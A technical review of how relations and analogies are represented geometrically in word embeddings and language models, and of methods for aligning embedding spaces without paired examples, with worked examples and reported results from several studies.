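In one brain-scanning experiment, people learned the order of two sets of unfamiliar objects at different times, from neighbouring pairs within each set. The patterns of brain activity suggested two parallel lines, one for each set, with objects of the same rank level with each other. The hidden layer of a neural network showed a similar arrangement. After very few examples linking the sets, people worked out the full combined order.

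*An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* describes artificial neural networks trained to learn new orders quickly. Training produced two strategies for learning an order, and only networks using the better one could also join two lists after seeing a single pair that linked them.

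## Analogies and relations as maps between entities

When two ordered sets lie along parallel lines, the step from one rank to the next is the same vector in both. Word embeddings have a similar regularity that doesn't depend on ordering. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is often "queen". On this account, a relation is a displacement with both a direction and a length.

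### The parallelogram

An analogy, "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to $b^*$", becomes the equation $a^*-a=b^*-b$, which makes the four words the corners of a parallelogram. The usual procedure, which *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* describes (*Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019)), picks the word $b'$ whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to $b+a^*-a$. If all vectors have length 1, this is the word with the highest value of

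$$\cos(b',b)+\cos(b',a^*)-\cos(b',a).$$

"Queen" therefore wins by being similar to "woman" and "king" and less similar to "man".

Cognitive scientists proposed the parallelogram model of analogy before word embeddings existed. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared it with people's judgments of how similar two relations are and found that it fits some kinds of relation better than others. They also argue that vector geometry limits the model. For example, the distance between two offsets is the same in either order, so in the model doctor–patient can't resemble lawyer–client more than lawyer–client resembles doctor–patient.

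### Ratios of co-occurrence

Nothing in the training of Word2Vec asks for parallelograms. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that its dot products approximate a simple statistic of the text, minus a constant. The statistic is pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c)},$$

which is positive when the word $c$ occurs near $w$ more often than it does in general. Subtracting the value for "man" from the value for "king" cancels both $p(c)$ and the constant:

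$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{king},c)-\mathrm{PMI}(\text{man},c)=\log\frac{p(c\mid\text{king})}{p(c\mid\text{man})}.$$

The parallelogram is therefore exact in the table of PMI values if, for every word $c$,

$$\frac{p(c\mid\text{king})}{p(c\mid\text{man})}=\frac{p(c\mid\text{queen})}{p(c\mid\text{woman})}.$$

For the analogy to hold exactly, if "crown" is 20 times as common near "king" as near "man", it must also be 20 times as common near "queen" as near "woman". "Bee" probably breaks this rule. If it is equally rare near "king" and "man" but 50 times as common near "queen" as near "woman", the entry for "bee" is off by $\log 50\approx3.9$.

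Getting from the table to the embeddings takes two more assumptions. The co-occurrence probabilities must be nonzero, because zero has no logarithm. Each embedding must also be a linear function of the word's row in the table, so that equal differences between rows become equal differences between embeddings.

Why should the ratios match? Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, answer in terms of paraphrase. They treat "king" and "woman" as a pair and look at which words surround the two when they occur together. For any pair, as Allen (2022) writes in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*,

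$$\mathrm{PMI}(\{a,b\},c)=\mathrm{PMI}(a,c)+\mathrm{PMI}(b,c)+\Delta_c,$$

where $\Delta_c$ depends on how much the presence of $c$ changes the tendency of $a$ and $b$ to occur together. If "king" with "woman" predicts the same surrounding words as "queen" with "man", and the $\Delta_c$ terms cancel, then king + woman = queen + man, which is the parallelogram rearranged. Any mismatch between the predicted words is a paraphrase error, and any leftover $\Delta_c$ is a dependence error.

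This equation is exact when it includes the error terms, so it explains a particular analogy only if those terms are small. Their size is hard to check for pairs such as "king" and "woman" that rarely occur together. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) rejects the explanation altogether.

### Excluding the input words

The standard test has a rule that the answer can't be one of the three input words. Without it, the method often returns one of them, as *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) points out. For vectors of length 1, the correct answer $b^*$ beats the input word $b$ only if

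$$(a^*-a)\cdot(b^*-b)\;>\;1-b\cdot b^*=\tfrac12\,\|b^*-b\|^2 .$$

If the two offsets are equally long, the angle between them has to be less than 60 degrees (a cosine above 0.5). *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) splits the score into similar terms and finds that real offsets are usually not similar enough.

Because the rule excludes the input words as answers, the method can succeed even if the offsets have nothing in common. Linzen (2016) raises this objection in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* for analogies such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to screaming". Suppose "scream" and "screaming" have a cosine of 0.8, no other word has a cosine above 0.5 with "scream", and the offset from "debug" to "debugging" is perpendicular to all of these words. The scores are then 1 for "scream", 0.8 for "screaming" and at most 0.5 for the rest. The rule removes "scream",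 so the method correctly picks "screaming", although the offset contributed nothing.

Linzen proposes comparing the offset method with baselines that ignore the offset, such as choosing the nearest neighbour of $b$, and also running each analogy backwards. Running it backwards reverses both offsets and leaves the angle between them unchanged, so any change in accuracy has to come from which words are close together. Closeness seems to matter a lot, because the method's accuracy falls as the words in the analogy become less similar.

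Some of the regularity remains when one measures the angle between offsets directly. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* compared offsets such as doctor to patient and lawyer to client across five professions in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The average cosine for each of the ten pairs of professions was between 0.25 and 0.55, higher than for at least 95% of shuffled pairings. Only the pair of medicine and dentistry exceeded 0.5. The offsets share a direction, though an analogy test that allowed the input words as answers would usually fail.

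### Above, below, left and right

Spatial relations should suit offsets well, because the opposite of a relation would be the same vector with its sign reversed, and "above and to the right" would be the sum of the vectors for "above" and "to the right". Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with sentences such as "The cup is above the table".

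| Comparison at layer 24 | Cosine, full space | Cosine, three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| "left" and the reverse of "right" | 0.96 | 0.997 |
| "above" and the reverse of "below" | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| "in front" and the reverse of "behind" | 0.11 | 0.995 |
| sums and the matching diagonals, average | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The last column comes from a principal component analysis, which makes the vectors look more opposed than they are. Such an analysis usually starts by subtracting the average vector. With two vectors, this step alone makes them exact opposites, and with six it also tends to make them more opposed. In the full space, only left and right are close to opposite.

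Tehenan and colleagues also added each direction to the activation at the last token and asked the model where the object was. The model output the intended direction in all 100 trials for "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", in 62 for "in front" and in 5 for "behind". These successes may mean only that the added vector makes a word such as "above" more likely. A more convincing test would use the vector to move the cup above the table and then ask which object is lower.

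### One matrix for each relation

A single offset can't be exact when several subjects share an object. Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong both played the trumpet, so an exact offset would require $s_1+v=s_2+v$, and the two musicians would need the same vector. In one widely used set of relations, an average of 189 landmarks share each continent. The offset can still give the right answer if adding it puts every landmark closer to its own continent than to any other, but the parallelogram is then only approximate.

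Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton had proposed a more flexible scheme around 2000, called linear relational embedding. It gives each relation its own matrix, so that $o\approx Ws$ for a subject $s$ and its object $o$. Later versions add a shift, which makes the map affine: $o\approx Ws+b$. For example, let a musician's vector contain a 1 or 0 for the trumpet, a 1 or 0 for the tuba, and the last two digits of a birth year. Then

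$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

sends both Davis, $(1,0,26)$, and Armstrong, $(1,0,1)$, to $(1,0)$. The matrix erases the difference between them. An offset is the special case in which $W$ changes nothing.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps in finished language models. They did not fit the map to labelled answers, as one would fit a probe, but took it from the model's own derivative. In "Miles Davis plays the", let $s$ be the activation at the last token of the name in some middle layer, and let $F(s)$ be the final activation, from which the model predicts the next word. $F$ is not linear, but close to any one subject $s_0$,

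$$F(s)\approx F(s_0)+W(s-s_0),\qquad W=\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{s_0},$$

so $b=F(s_0)-Ws_0$. They averaged $W$ and $b$ over eight subjects and multiplied $W$ by a constant $\beta$, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The constant is necessary because the derivative underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another, by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3 in the four relations they report. One would expect this if each answer sits on a plateau, where small changes to the subject have little effect.

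They scored the maps in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which $\beta Ws+b$ gives the same next token as the full model. Causality is the success rate of edits made by running the map backwards. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the output $o'$ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and added

$$\Delta s=W^{\dagger}(o'-o)$$

to Davis's activation. Here $W^\dagger$ is an approximate inverse that uses only the directions $W$ affects most, since the others would mainly amplify noise.

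The affine map's faithfulness averaged 0.59 over 47 relations in GPT-J. It was 0.43 without the factor $\beta$ and 0.17 with the shift alone. Adding a fixed offset to the subject's activation also did worse than the affine map. The map worked well for superlatives (about 0.93) and capital cities (about 0.85), and less well for people's occupations (about 0.44). For company CEOs, no linear method exceeded 0.06, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. The clearest failures were relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for one layer to encode linearly.

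The edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, so these directions affect the model's answers. But an edit counts as a success whenever the model gives the target answer, even if the edit makes the model treat Davis as Stevens in every respect. A more specific test would check that the model still answers other questions about Davis correctly.

Like an accurate coordinate probe, an affine map reveals little about the distances between subjects, because $W$ can erase most of what separates them.

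### Why only some relations have a map

The contrast between relations persists in newer models. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) report that the map matched OLMo-3-7B's answer for 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They argue that the difference lies mostly in what a subject's activation already contains. To test this, they computed the derivative for a prompt that mentions no relation, "… is known for", and checked how highly the resulting map ranked the model's answer to each relation.

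This ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness over 28 relations, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. In GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, reading words directly from the subject's activation, without a map, predicted faithfulness better. OLMo's free text is consistent with the ranking result. It mentioned the country 96% of the time when writing about a city, but the father only 11% of the time when writing about a person.

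The map from a name to a gender is more faithful than the neutral prompt predicts, presumably because there are only two possible answers. Counting only the first token of each answer also inflates some scores. For example, when the relation was the university a person attended, the model's answer was "University" for 54 of 91 people.

Rohweder and colleagues then swapped parts of the maps between relations, using 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The capital-city map named 12 of the capitals correctly. It still named 12 when they replaced its subject term, $\beta Ws$, with the largest-city map's, but none when they removed the term. The map therefore seems to return capitals mainly because of the constant $b$. This supports part of the offset idea, since related relations may share a matrix and differ by a fixed vector.

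Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps extract coarse properties, such as "country of", which works for both capital cities and foods. This also explains why a collection of maps compresses well. The exchange experiment used few subjects and closely related relations, so it does not show whether relations such as capitals and currencies also share a matrix.

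### Reversed facts

A map from subject to object need not work in the other direction. Language models have a related weakness, the reversal curse, where a model trained on "A is the parent of B" often fails to infer "B is the child of A". *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how the model represents relations and proposes a bilinear form, which uses a matrix $M$ to score a subject and an object together.

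| Form | When the relation holds | Several subjects with one object | Opposite relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | $o=s+v$ | only if the subjects coincide | $-v$ |
| Affine | $o=Ws+b$ | if $W$ erases their differences | requires inverting $W$ |
| Bilinear | $s^\top M\,o$ is high | allowed | $M^\top$ |

Kim and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people. For half the families, the training data left out every statement about who someone's father or mother was, but statements about sons, daughters, husbands and wives gave enough information to infer the missing parents. All 27 networks learned the training data perfectly, but none trained with a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) below 1.0 could infer the missing parents reliably. With stronger weight decay, some reached nearly perfect accuracy and others still failed.

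In a network that succeeded, a bilinear probe identified relatives with over 95% accuracy in the middle layers. Offsets and affine maps stayed near 33%, the accuracy a probe would reach using only the family and the relation, not the subject. All three did badly in a network that failed.

This comparison doesn't show that the relations are bilinear rather than affine. The score $s^\top Mo$ is the dot product of $M^\top s$ with $o$, so the bilinear probe also applies a linear map to the subject. The two methods differ in how the matrix was obtained. Kim and colleagues fitted about 800,000 weights to 1,250 people, whereas the affine map came from derivatives at ten examples per relation. The probe generalised to new families, so the structure it found was real, but a fitted affine map might have found it too.

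The matrices also passed two algebraic tests. Transposing the matrix for "husband" gave a working matrix for "wife", as expected, since $s^\top Mo$ and $o^\top M^\top s$ are equal. Multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave a working matrix for "father", which is more informative because fitting single relations doesn't guarantee it.

When Kim and colleagues edited networks to give a woman a new husband, those with accurate bilinear probes also tended to update her children's father. Across networks, probe accuracy accounted for 94% of the variation in how well such implied facts were updated. Kim and colleagues didn't intervene on the bilinear structure itself, so the accurate probes and the correct updates could both result from whatever made some networks generalise. They also leave open whether large pretrained models have this structure. Qin and colleagues' edits to family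 relations suggest that pretrained models don't always link the two directions of a relation.

### Water and temperature

"Boiling water" corresponds to 100 °C and "icy water" to about 1 °C. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* finds that the steps between such descriptions and the steps between their temperatures have a similar arrangement but point in almost unrelated directions. The relation is therefore not a constant offset, which would make the step from "icy water" to "boiling water" the same vector as the step from 1 °C to 100 °C.

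The study represents each concept by averaging Gemma's activations over texts that express it and subtracting the average over texts that don't. The 18 water words, from "ice" and "slush" to "hot water" and "steam", form three ladders from cold to warm. Steps between words on the same ladder give 49 differences, each with a counterpart among the Celsius temperatures. The texts for the water words contain no numerical temperatures, and vice versa.

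Within each domain, the study computes the cosine distance between every pair of steps, which gives two tables of 1,176 distances each. At layer 10, the rank correlation between the tables is 0.62, but corresponding steps in the two domains have an average cosine similarity of 0.07.

The correlation of 0.62 should be compared with a baseline of 0.31, the average after shuffling which water word goes with which temperature. The baseline is above zero because steps share endpoints. If four points are all equally far apart, two steps that start at the same point have a cosine of 0.5, two joined end to start have −0.5, and two with no point in common have 0. Any other four equidistant points give the same cosines, however the two sets are paired, so the correlation is 1 even if the sets are unrelated. Real concepts aren't equidistant, which weakens the effect without removing it.

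The correlation of 0.62 is still well above chance, since 95% of the shuffles score below 0.41. Comparing the concept vectors instead of the steps between them avoids the shared endpoints. The shuffled correlations then average zero and the true correlation is 0.33, so the agreement is weaker than it looks from the correlation of 0.62.

Two sets of points can have the same arrangement even when the directions between their points differ. For example, four water words could sit at the corners of a rectangle in the first two dimensions of a space, and their temperatures at the corners of an identical rectangle in the next two. The angles between steps are the same in both rectangles, but each step between words is perpendicular to the corresponding step between temperatures. No single offset leads from each word to its temperature, but one matrix that rotates the first pair of dimensions into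 the second maps all four words to their temperatures. The study therefore tests for a shape-preserving relation map without fitting the map, and finds an approximate second-order isomorphism between the two domains.

The match doesn't show that temperature is what the domains share. Any two sets of concepts that lie in order along similar curves might match in this way. Comparing the water words with an unrelated scale, such as ages or prices, would help test this. The study also acknowledges that it doesn't test whether Gemma uses the match when it answers questions about boiling water.

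The same method gave mixed results for metaphors and professions.

| Domains, layer 10 | Average cosine of corresponding steps | Does the arrangement match better than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Water and Celsius | 0.07 | yes |
| Size and importance | 0.23 | yes |
| War and argument | 0.12 | yes |
| Food and ideas | 0.11 | yes, but not without one weak pair |
| Two professions | 0.36 | in 2 of 10 cases |

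The professions come closest to the parallelogram but show the least evidence of a matching arrangement. This may be partly because each has only six roles, so steps that share endpoints make up most of each table, and even mismatched roles give high correlations. The correlation between medicine and law was 0.84, but about 15% of shuffled role pairings gave one at least as high.

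## Matching two embedding spaces without paired examples

The comparison of water words with temperatures relied on knowing which word goes with which temperature. Suppose researchers train one set of word embeddings on English text and another on Italian text, and have no dictionary. The axes of the two spaces are unrelated, so the distance from an English vector to an Italian one is meaningless. The researchers can compare only the distances within each language. If the distances between corresponding words were the same in both languages, they could build a dictionary by finding an order of the Italian words that makes the two distance matrices equal.

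Matching two spaces without paired examples is a harder test than RSA, where the pairing is given. Two distance matrices can have a significant correlation that is too weak to show which items correspond.

### When several matchings fit equally well

If a space is symmetric, a method that uses only distances can't identify the correct matching. For example, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm form a rectangle on their map, and a half turn or a reflection in either direction leaves that rectangle unchanged. Four of the 24 possible matchings between two unlabelled copies of the map therefore reproduce every distance exactly, but only one of the four is correct.

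An irregular item removes the ambiguity. If a fifth town, Fir, lies 1 km from Alder on the straight road to Birch, it is 3 km from Birch, 4.24 km from Cedar and 3.16 km from Elm, so only the correct matching fits. Similarly, a ring of twelve evenly spaced months matches itself in 24 ways, so other words, such as those for skiing and beaches, are needed to tell January from July. A large vocabulary is unlikely to be exactly symmetrical, but when distances are noisy, a wrong matching that fits almost as well causes the same problem.

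### The paired case

The problem is easy if a dictionary supplies some of the pairs. Put the English vectors for those pairs in the columns of $X$ and their Italian partners in the same columns of $Y$. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection $W$ that brings the two sets closest together:

$$\min_{W^\top W=I}\ \|WX-Y\|_F^2 .$$

Since $W$ doesn't change any lengths, minimising this is the same as maximising the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $W^\top YX^\top$. A singular value decomposition writes $YX^\top=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace is then that of $Z\Sigma$, with $Z=V^\top W^\top U$. This $Z$ is also orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the best choice is $Z=I$. That gives

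$$W=UV^\top ,$$

a solution that Peter Schönemann published in 1966. For the earlier distorted copy of the four towns, the formula gives a turn of 94.3 degrees instead of 90, because Cedar is in the wrong place.

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues used 5,000 known word pairs to fit an unrestricted linear map between the embedding spaces of two languages. Later researchers got better translations by requiring the map to be orthogonal, which preserves distances. This suggests that distances in the two spaces are similar, although the restriction could also have helped by giving the map less freedom to fit noise.

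Without a dictionary, both the pairs and the rotation are unknown. The pairs would determine the rotation by Procrustes, and a good rotation would let us find the pairs, because it puts each English vector near its translation. Most unpaired methods start with a rough guess at either the pairs or the rotation and improve it.

### Adversarial alignment

In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) first guessed a rotation from the English vectors to the Italian ones. They chose it to make the rotated English vectors, as a group, indistinguishable from the Italian vectors, hoping that this would also match each word with its translation.

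1. A second network, the discriminator, learns to estimate whether a vector is a mapped English one, $Wx_i$, or an Italian one, $y_j$. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing $W$ so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. The loss for $W$ is
$$-\frac1n\sum_i\log P(\text{Italian}\mid Wx_i)-\frac1m\sum_j\log P(\text{English}\mid y_j).$$
An extra update after each step keeps $W$ close to orthogonal.
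2. The method then looks for frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages, treats them as a dictionary, and solves the Procrustes problem for them.
3. To translate a word, it picks the Italian word with the highest corrected similarity to the mapped English vector.

The correction lowers the scores of hubs, which are vectors close to so many others that they come up as the translation of many different words. If $r$ is a vector's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language, the corrected score for a mapped word $Wx$ and a candidate translation $y$ is $2\cos(Wx,y)-r(Wx)-r(y)$. Suppose the right translation has a cosine of 0.60 with the mapped word and an $r$ of 0.4, while a hub has a cosine of 0.65 and an $r$ of 0.6. Without the $r(Wx)$ term, which is the same for both, the right translation scores 0.8 and the hub 0.7.

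Conneau and colleagues also tried a simpler starting point, matching the directions in which each cloud varies most, but it failed. One difficulty is that each direction could point either way. This leaves four possibilities for the rectangle of towns, which are its four symmetries, and $2^{300}$ for 300-dimensional embeddings.

The table shows the percentage of 1,500 English test words whose top-ranked translation among 200,000 candidates was correct. All embeddings came from Wikipedia.

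| English to | Procrustes with 5,000 pairs | Adversarial, step 1 only | Adversarial with refinement | Gromov-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4 | 75.7 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| French | 81.1 | 77.8 | 82.3 | 81.3 |
| German | 73.5 | 70.1 | 74.0 | 71.9 |
| Russian | 51.7 | 37.2 | 44.0 | 45.1 |
| Chinese | 42.7 | 23.4 | 32.5 | not reported |
| Esperanto | 29.3 | 18.6 | 28.2 | not reported |

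For the closely related languages, the unpaired method does as well as the one with a dictionary, and can do better, perhaps because refinement can use more than 5,000 pairs. These results strongly suggested that the embedding spaces have similar internal distances. But Wikipedia covers many of the same topics in every language, which makes embeddings trained on it more alike. English–Italian accuracy was 66.2% with Wikipedia embeddings and 45.1% with embeddings from general web pages.

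### Self-learning from similarity profiles

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, first guess which words are translations of each other. They take each word's similarities to the words in its own language and sort them from highest to lowest. Sorting discards which word each value belongs to, so the sorted lists can be compared across languages. If the two embedding spaces were exact copies, a word and its translation would have identical lists.

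If the profiles use distances instead of similarities, every town in the original rectangle has the profile 3, 4, 5, so the profiles cannot distinguish the towns. After Fir is added to the map, Alder's profile is 1, 3, 4, 5, Birch's is 3, 3, 4, 5, and all five profiles are different.

Real profiles match words very poorly. For English and Italian, the first dictionary was only 0.52% correct. The method then alternates between solving the Procrustes problem for the current dictionary and building a new dictionary from the rotated vectors. Each round ignores a random subset of the similarities, 90% of them at first and fewer later. *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (2019) explains that this lets the method explore more possible pairs and escape poor solutions. Accuracy rose to 48%, but it stayed near zero when the loop started from a random dictionary, so the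 weak signal in the profiles was essential.

Artetxe and his co-authors compared their method with the adversarial one on embeddings from web crawls and news, running each ten times.

| English to | Adversarial, best run | Adversarial runs above 5% | Self-learning, average | Gromov-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 45.4 | 3 of 10 | 48.1 | 49.2 |
| German | 47.3 | 9 of 10 | 48.2 | 46.5 |
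| Spanish | 36.2 | 6 of 10 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| Finnish | 1.6 | 0 of 10 | 32.6 | 18.3 |

Self-learning worked in all ten runs for every language.

### Gromov-Wasserstein matching

The last column of both tables comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*. Their method compares the two similarity matrices directly and needs no rotation to find the matches. Let $C_{ik}$ be the cosine similarity of English words $i$ and $k$, and $C'_{jl}$ that of Italian words $j$ and $l$. The unknown is a table $\Gamma$ whose entry $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the share of weight that links word $i$ to word $j$. With $n$ words in each language, every row and every column of $\Gamma$ adds up to $1/n$. The method looks for

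$$\min_\Gamma\ \sum_{i,j,k,l}\tfrac12\big(C_{ik}-C'_{jl}\big)^2\,\Gamma_{ij}\,\Gamma_{kl}.$$

Linking $i$ to $j$ and $k$ to $l$ therefore carries a small penalty if $i$ and $k$ are about as similar as $j$ and $l$. The algorithm uses the current $\Gamma$ to compute a penalty for each possible link, finds the table with the lowest total penalty, and repeats.

The rectangle shows why the search is difficult. When $C$ and $C'$ hold distances, each of its four exact matchings has an objective value of zero. An even blend of two of them has a higher value because it links some town to two different places, which are a positive distance apart, while the town is at zero distance from itself. The solutions are therefore separate minima, and a search that moves downhill can end in the wrong one.

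Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola matched 20,000 words per language this way and used Procrustes to extend the result to the rest. An average run took 37 minutes, compared with 957 for the adversarial method on the same computer. English–Spanish accuracy on the harder data was only 12.5% until they rescaled the two distance matrices to the same range. They list an English–Russian score of 52.4% for the adversarial method, but Conneau and colleagues themselves report 44.0%, so it isn't clear which method does better on that pair.

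The minimum cost also serves as a distance between languages. It was small among the Romance languages and largest for Chinese, as one might expect, but English was far from both German and French.

*Learning aligned embeddings for semi-supervised word translation using Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2020) argues that the matching with the lowest overall cost may not be the correct translation. The rectangle is an extreme case. *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (2018) presents a related method that looks for the pairs and the rotation together, and reports that it does significantly better than adversarial training.

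### Distant languages and different texts

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, reran the adversarial method on more languages. The method reached 82% from English to Spanish, 47% to Polish, 45% to Hungarian and 33% to Turkish, but less than 0.1% to Estonian, Finnish and Greek. A much larger Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words didn't help.

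Even between related languages like English and Spanish, accuracy was close to zero when the two sets of embeddings came from different kinds of text, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents. It was also close to zero when the English and Spanish embeddings were trained with different standard algorithms, although the Spanish embeddings matched people's similarity judgments about equally well under both algorithms.

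Much of the failure comes from the search not finding the match, rather than from differences between the geometries. Søgaard and colleagues also built a starting dictionary from words spelled identically in both languages and applied Procrustes to it. This gave 28% for Finnish, 31% for Estonian and 43% for Greek, so a useful rotation existed that adversarial training had missed. About one adversarial run in ten on these languages did as well as on Turkish. The self-learning results for Finnish also support this explanation.

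The geometries do differ as well, since 28% is far below the 83% that the same procedure gave for Spanish. Søgaard and colleagues linked each word to its nearest neighbours and found that the resulting graphs didn't match even for the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations. To measure the mismatch, they compared the largest eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the two graphs' Laplacians:

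$$\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\lambda_{1,i}-\lambda_{2,i}\big)^2 .$$

Across eight language pairs, a larger $\Delta$ went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of about −0.89, though three of the accuracies were almost zero. Computing $\Delta$ this way also requires the translations, so it can't predict success for a pair of languages without a dictionary.

### Describing items by their distances to anchors

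A few known pairs make a rotation unnecessary. Relative representations, the method that Moschella and colleagues used to compare fastText with Word2Vec, replace each vector $e_i$ with its similarities to a fixed list of anchors $a_1,\dots,a_N$:

$$r_i=\big(\mathrm{sim}(e_i,e_{a_1}),\ \dots,\ \mathrm{sim}(e_i,e_{a_N})\big).$$

Rotating the whole space changes none of these numbers.

Kiefer and Buckley (2023), in *Relative representations for cognitive graphs*, point out the formal link to RSA. If every item is an anchor, $r_i$ is item $i$'s row in the similarity matrix. The anchors must be the same items, or known counterparts, in both systems, because otherwise the entries in the two lists don't correspond. The sorted profiles of Artetxe and colleagues are in effect relative representations that don't record which anchor each number belongs to, which is why they need no pairs and contain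 so little information.

Kiefer and Buckley also convert similarities back into a vector by averaging the anchors' vectors in the second system, giving more weight to anchors that are more similar to the item in the first system. They tested this on small simulated agents that learn the layout of a room from random walks. For two agents that had learned the same room, directly matching their internal states recovered one agent's best guess about its location from the other's 84% of the time. The anchor method gave comparable results.

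### Translating between text-embedding models

The methods for words assume that one rotation can align the two spaces. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which uses a neural network to translate vectors between models that embed whole texts. Each model has its own input adapter $A$ and output adapter $B$, and all of them share a translator $T$. A vector $u$ from model 1 becomes $B_2(T(A_1(u)))$ in the space of model 2.

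The training data contain no text with vectors from both models. Four losses take the place of pairs:

- an adversarial loss, as in word translation, which makes translated vectors resemble the target model's real ones;
- a reconstruction loss, for sending a vector through $T$ and back to its own space;
- a cycle loss, for translating to the other space and back again;
- a geometry loss, which penalises changes in the dot products between texts.

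The geometry loss matters because a flexible network could satisfy the first three losses while assigning texts to the wrong vectors, as long as the mapping was reversible. Preserving the dot products rules out most of these mismatches. The method therefore assumes, rather than shows, that the two models share a geometry, and it would translate poorly if they arranged texts very differently.

Jha and colleagues tested translations in batches of 8,192 texts and checked how highly the correct vector ranked within the batch. The following results are for translations into the space of GTR, a Google model.

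| Method | Average cosine with the correct vector | Correct vector ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 |
| Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| No translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |

Optimal transport, which matches the two sets of vectors, had nearly as high a cosine but almost never found the right text. This is probably because most vectors in the target space point in similar directions, so even a wrong vector has a high cosine with the correct one. The ranks are therefore better evidence, and 99% is remarkable without any pairs. However, the training and test texts came from the same collection, Natural Questions, so this result doesn't show whether the method works on mismatched texts, where the adversarial method failed for English and Spanish.

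Jha and colleagues also report that translated vectors can be used to classify the original texts and infer some of their attributes. A database that stores only vectors from an unknown model may therefore leak information about its documents. The simpler *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the network with a linear transformation. A linear map that works as well would be stronger evidence of shared geometry, because it is much less able to reshape one space to match another.

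### Are models converging on one geometry?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed an explanation for such matches, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks improve, they converge on the same statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture or type of data. As part of their evidence, they compared language models with image models on captioned images. Better language models shared more nearest neighbours with the image models, but the overlap reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that is a lot. The greater similarity of small networks trained on several city tasks fits the hypothesis on a toy scale.

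Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, offer some of the best recent support. They measured how a word's activation moves in 23 language models from six families when the prompt changes, for example from a neutral one to one about the feelings the word evokes. Each word moves in its own direction, but the pattern of similarities among these movements is partly shared across models. To test this, they predicted a word's movement in one model by averaging other words' movements in that model, with weights taken from a different model. The predictions were significantly better than chance.

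In models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam, the movements were also more similar to those in Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model tested. This similarity had a correlation of 0.78 with exam score, but its correlation with model size was 0.31 and not significant. The hypothesis predicts this trend, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may also have had better training data. Models trained on much the same text could become alike without converging on reality.

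Image models trained on different inputs avoid part of this objection. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models separately on different views of the same scenes, then used paired images to fit a linear map between them. They describe the two spaces as related by an approximate isometry, but their formal definition allows any invertible linear map, which can stretch distances a great deal. They also compute their main measure of agreement between distances only after applying the fitted map. According to their theory, at zero error, any invertible linear transformation of a model's vectors does equally well in training. This explains why one model's vectors might be readable from another's, but not why the original distances would match.

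Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that common similarity measures give higher scores to larger networks even without real agreement. After they corrected for this with permutation tests, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Hu and colleagues use the same correction, and their results suggest that some agreement in overall geometry remains among language models.

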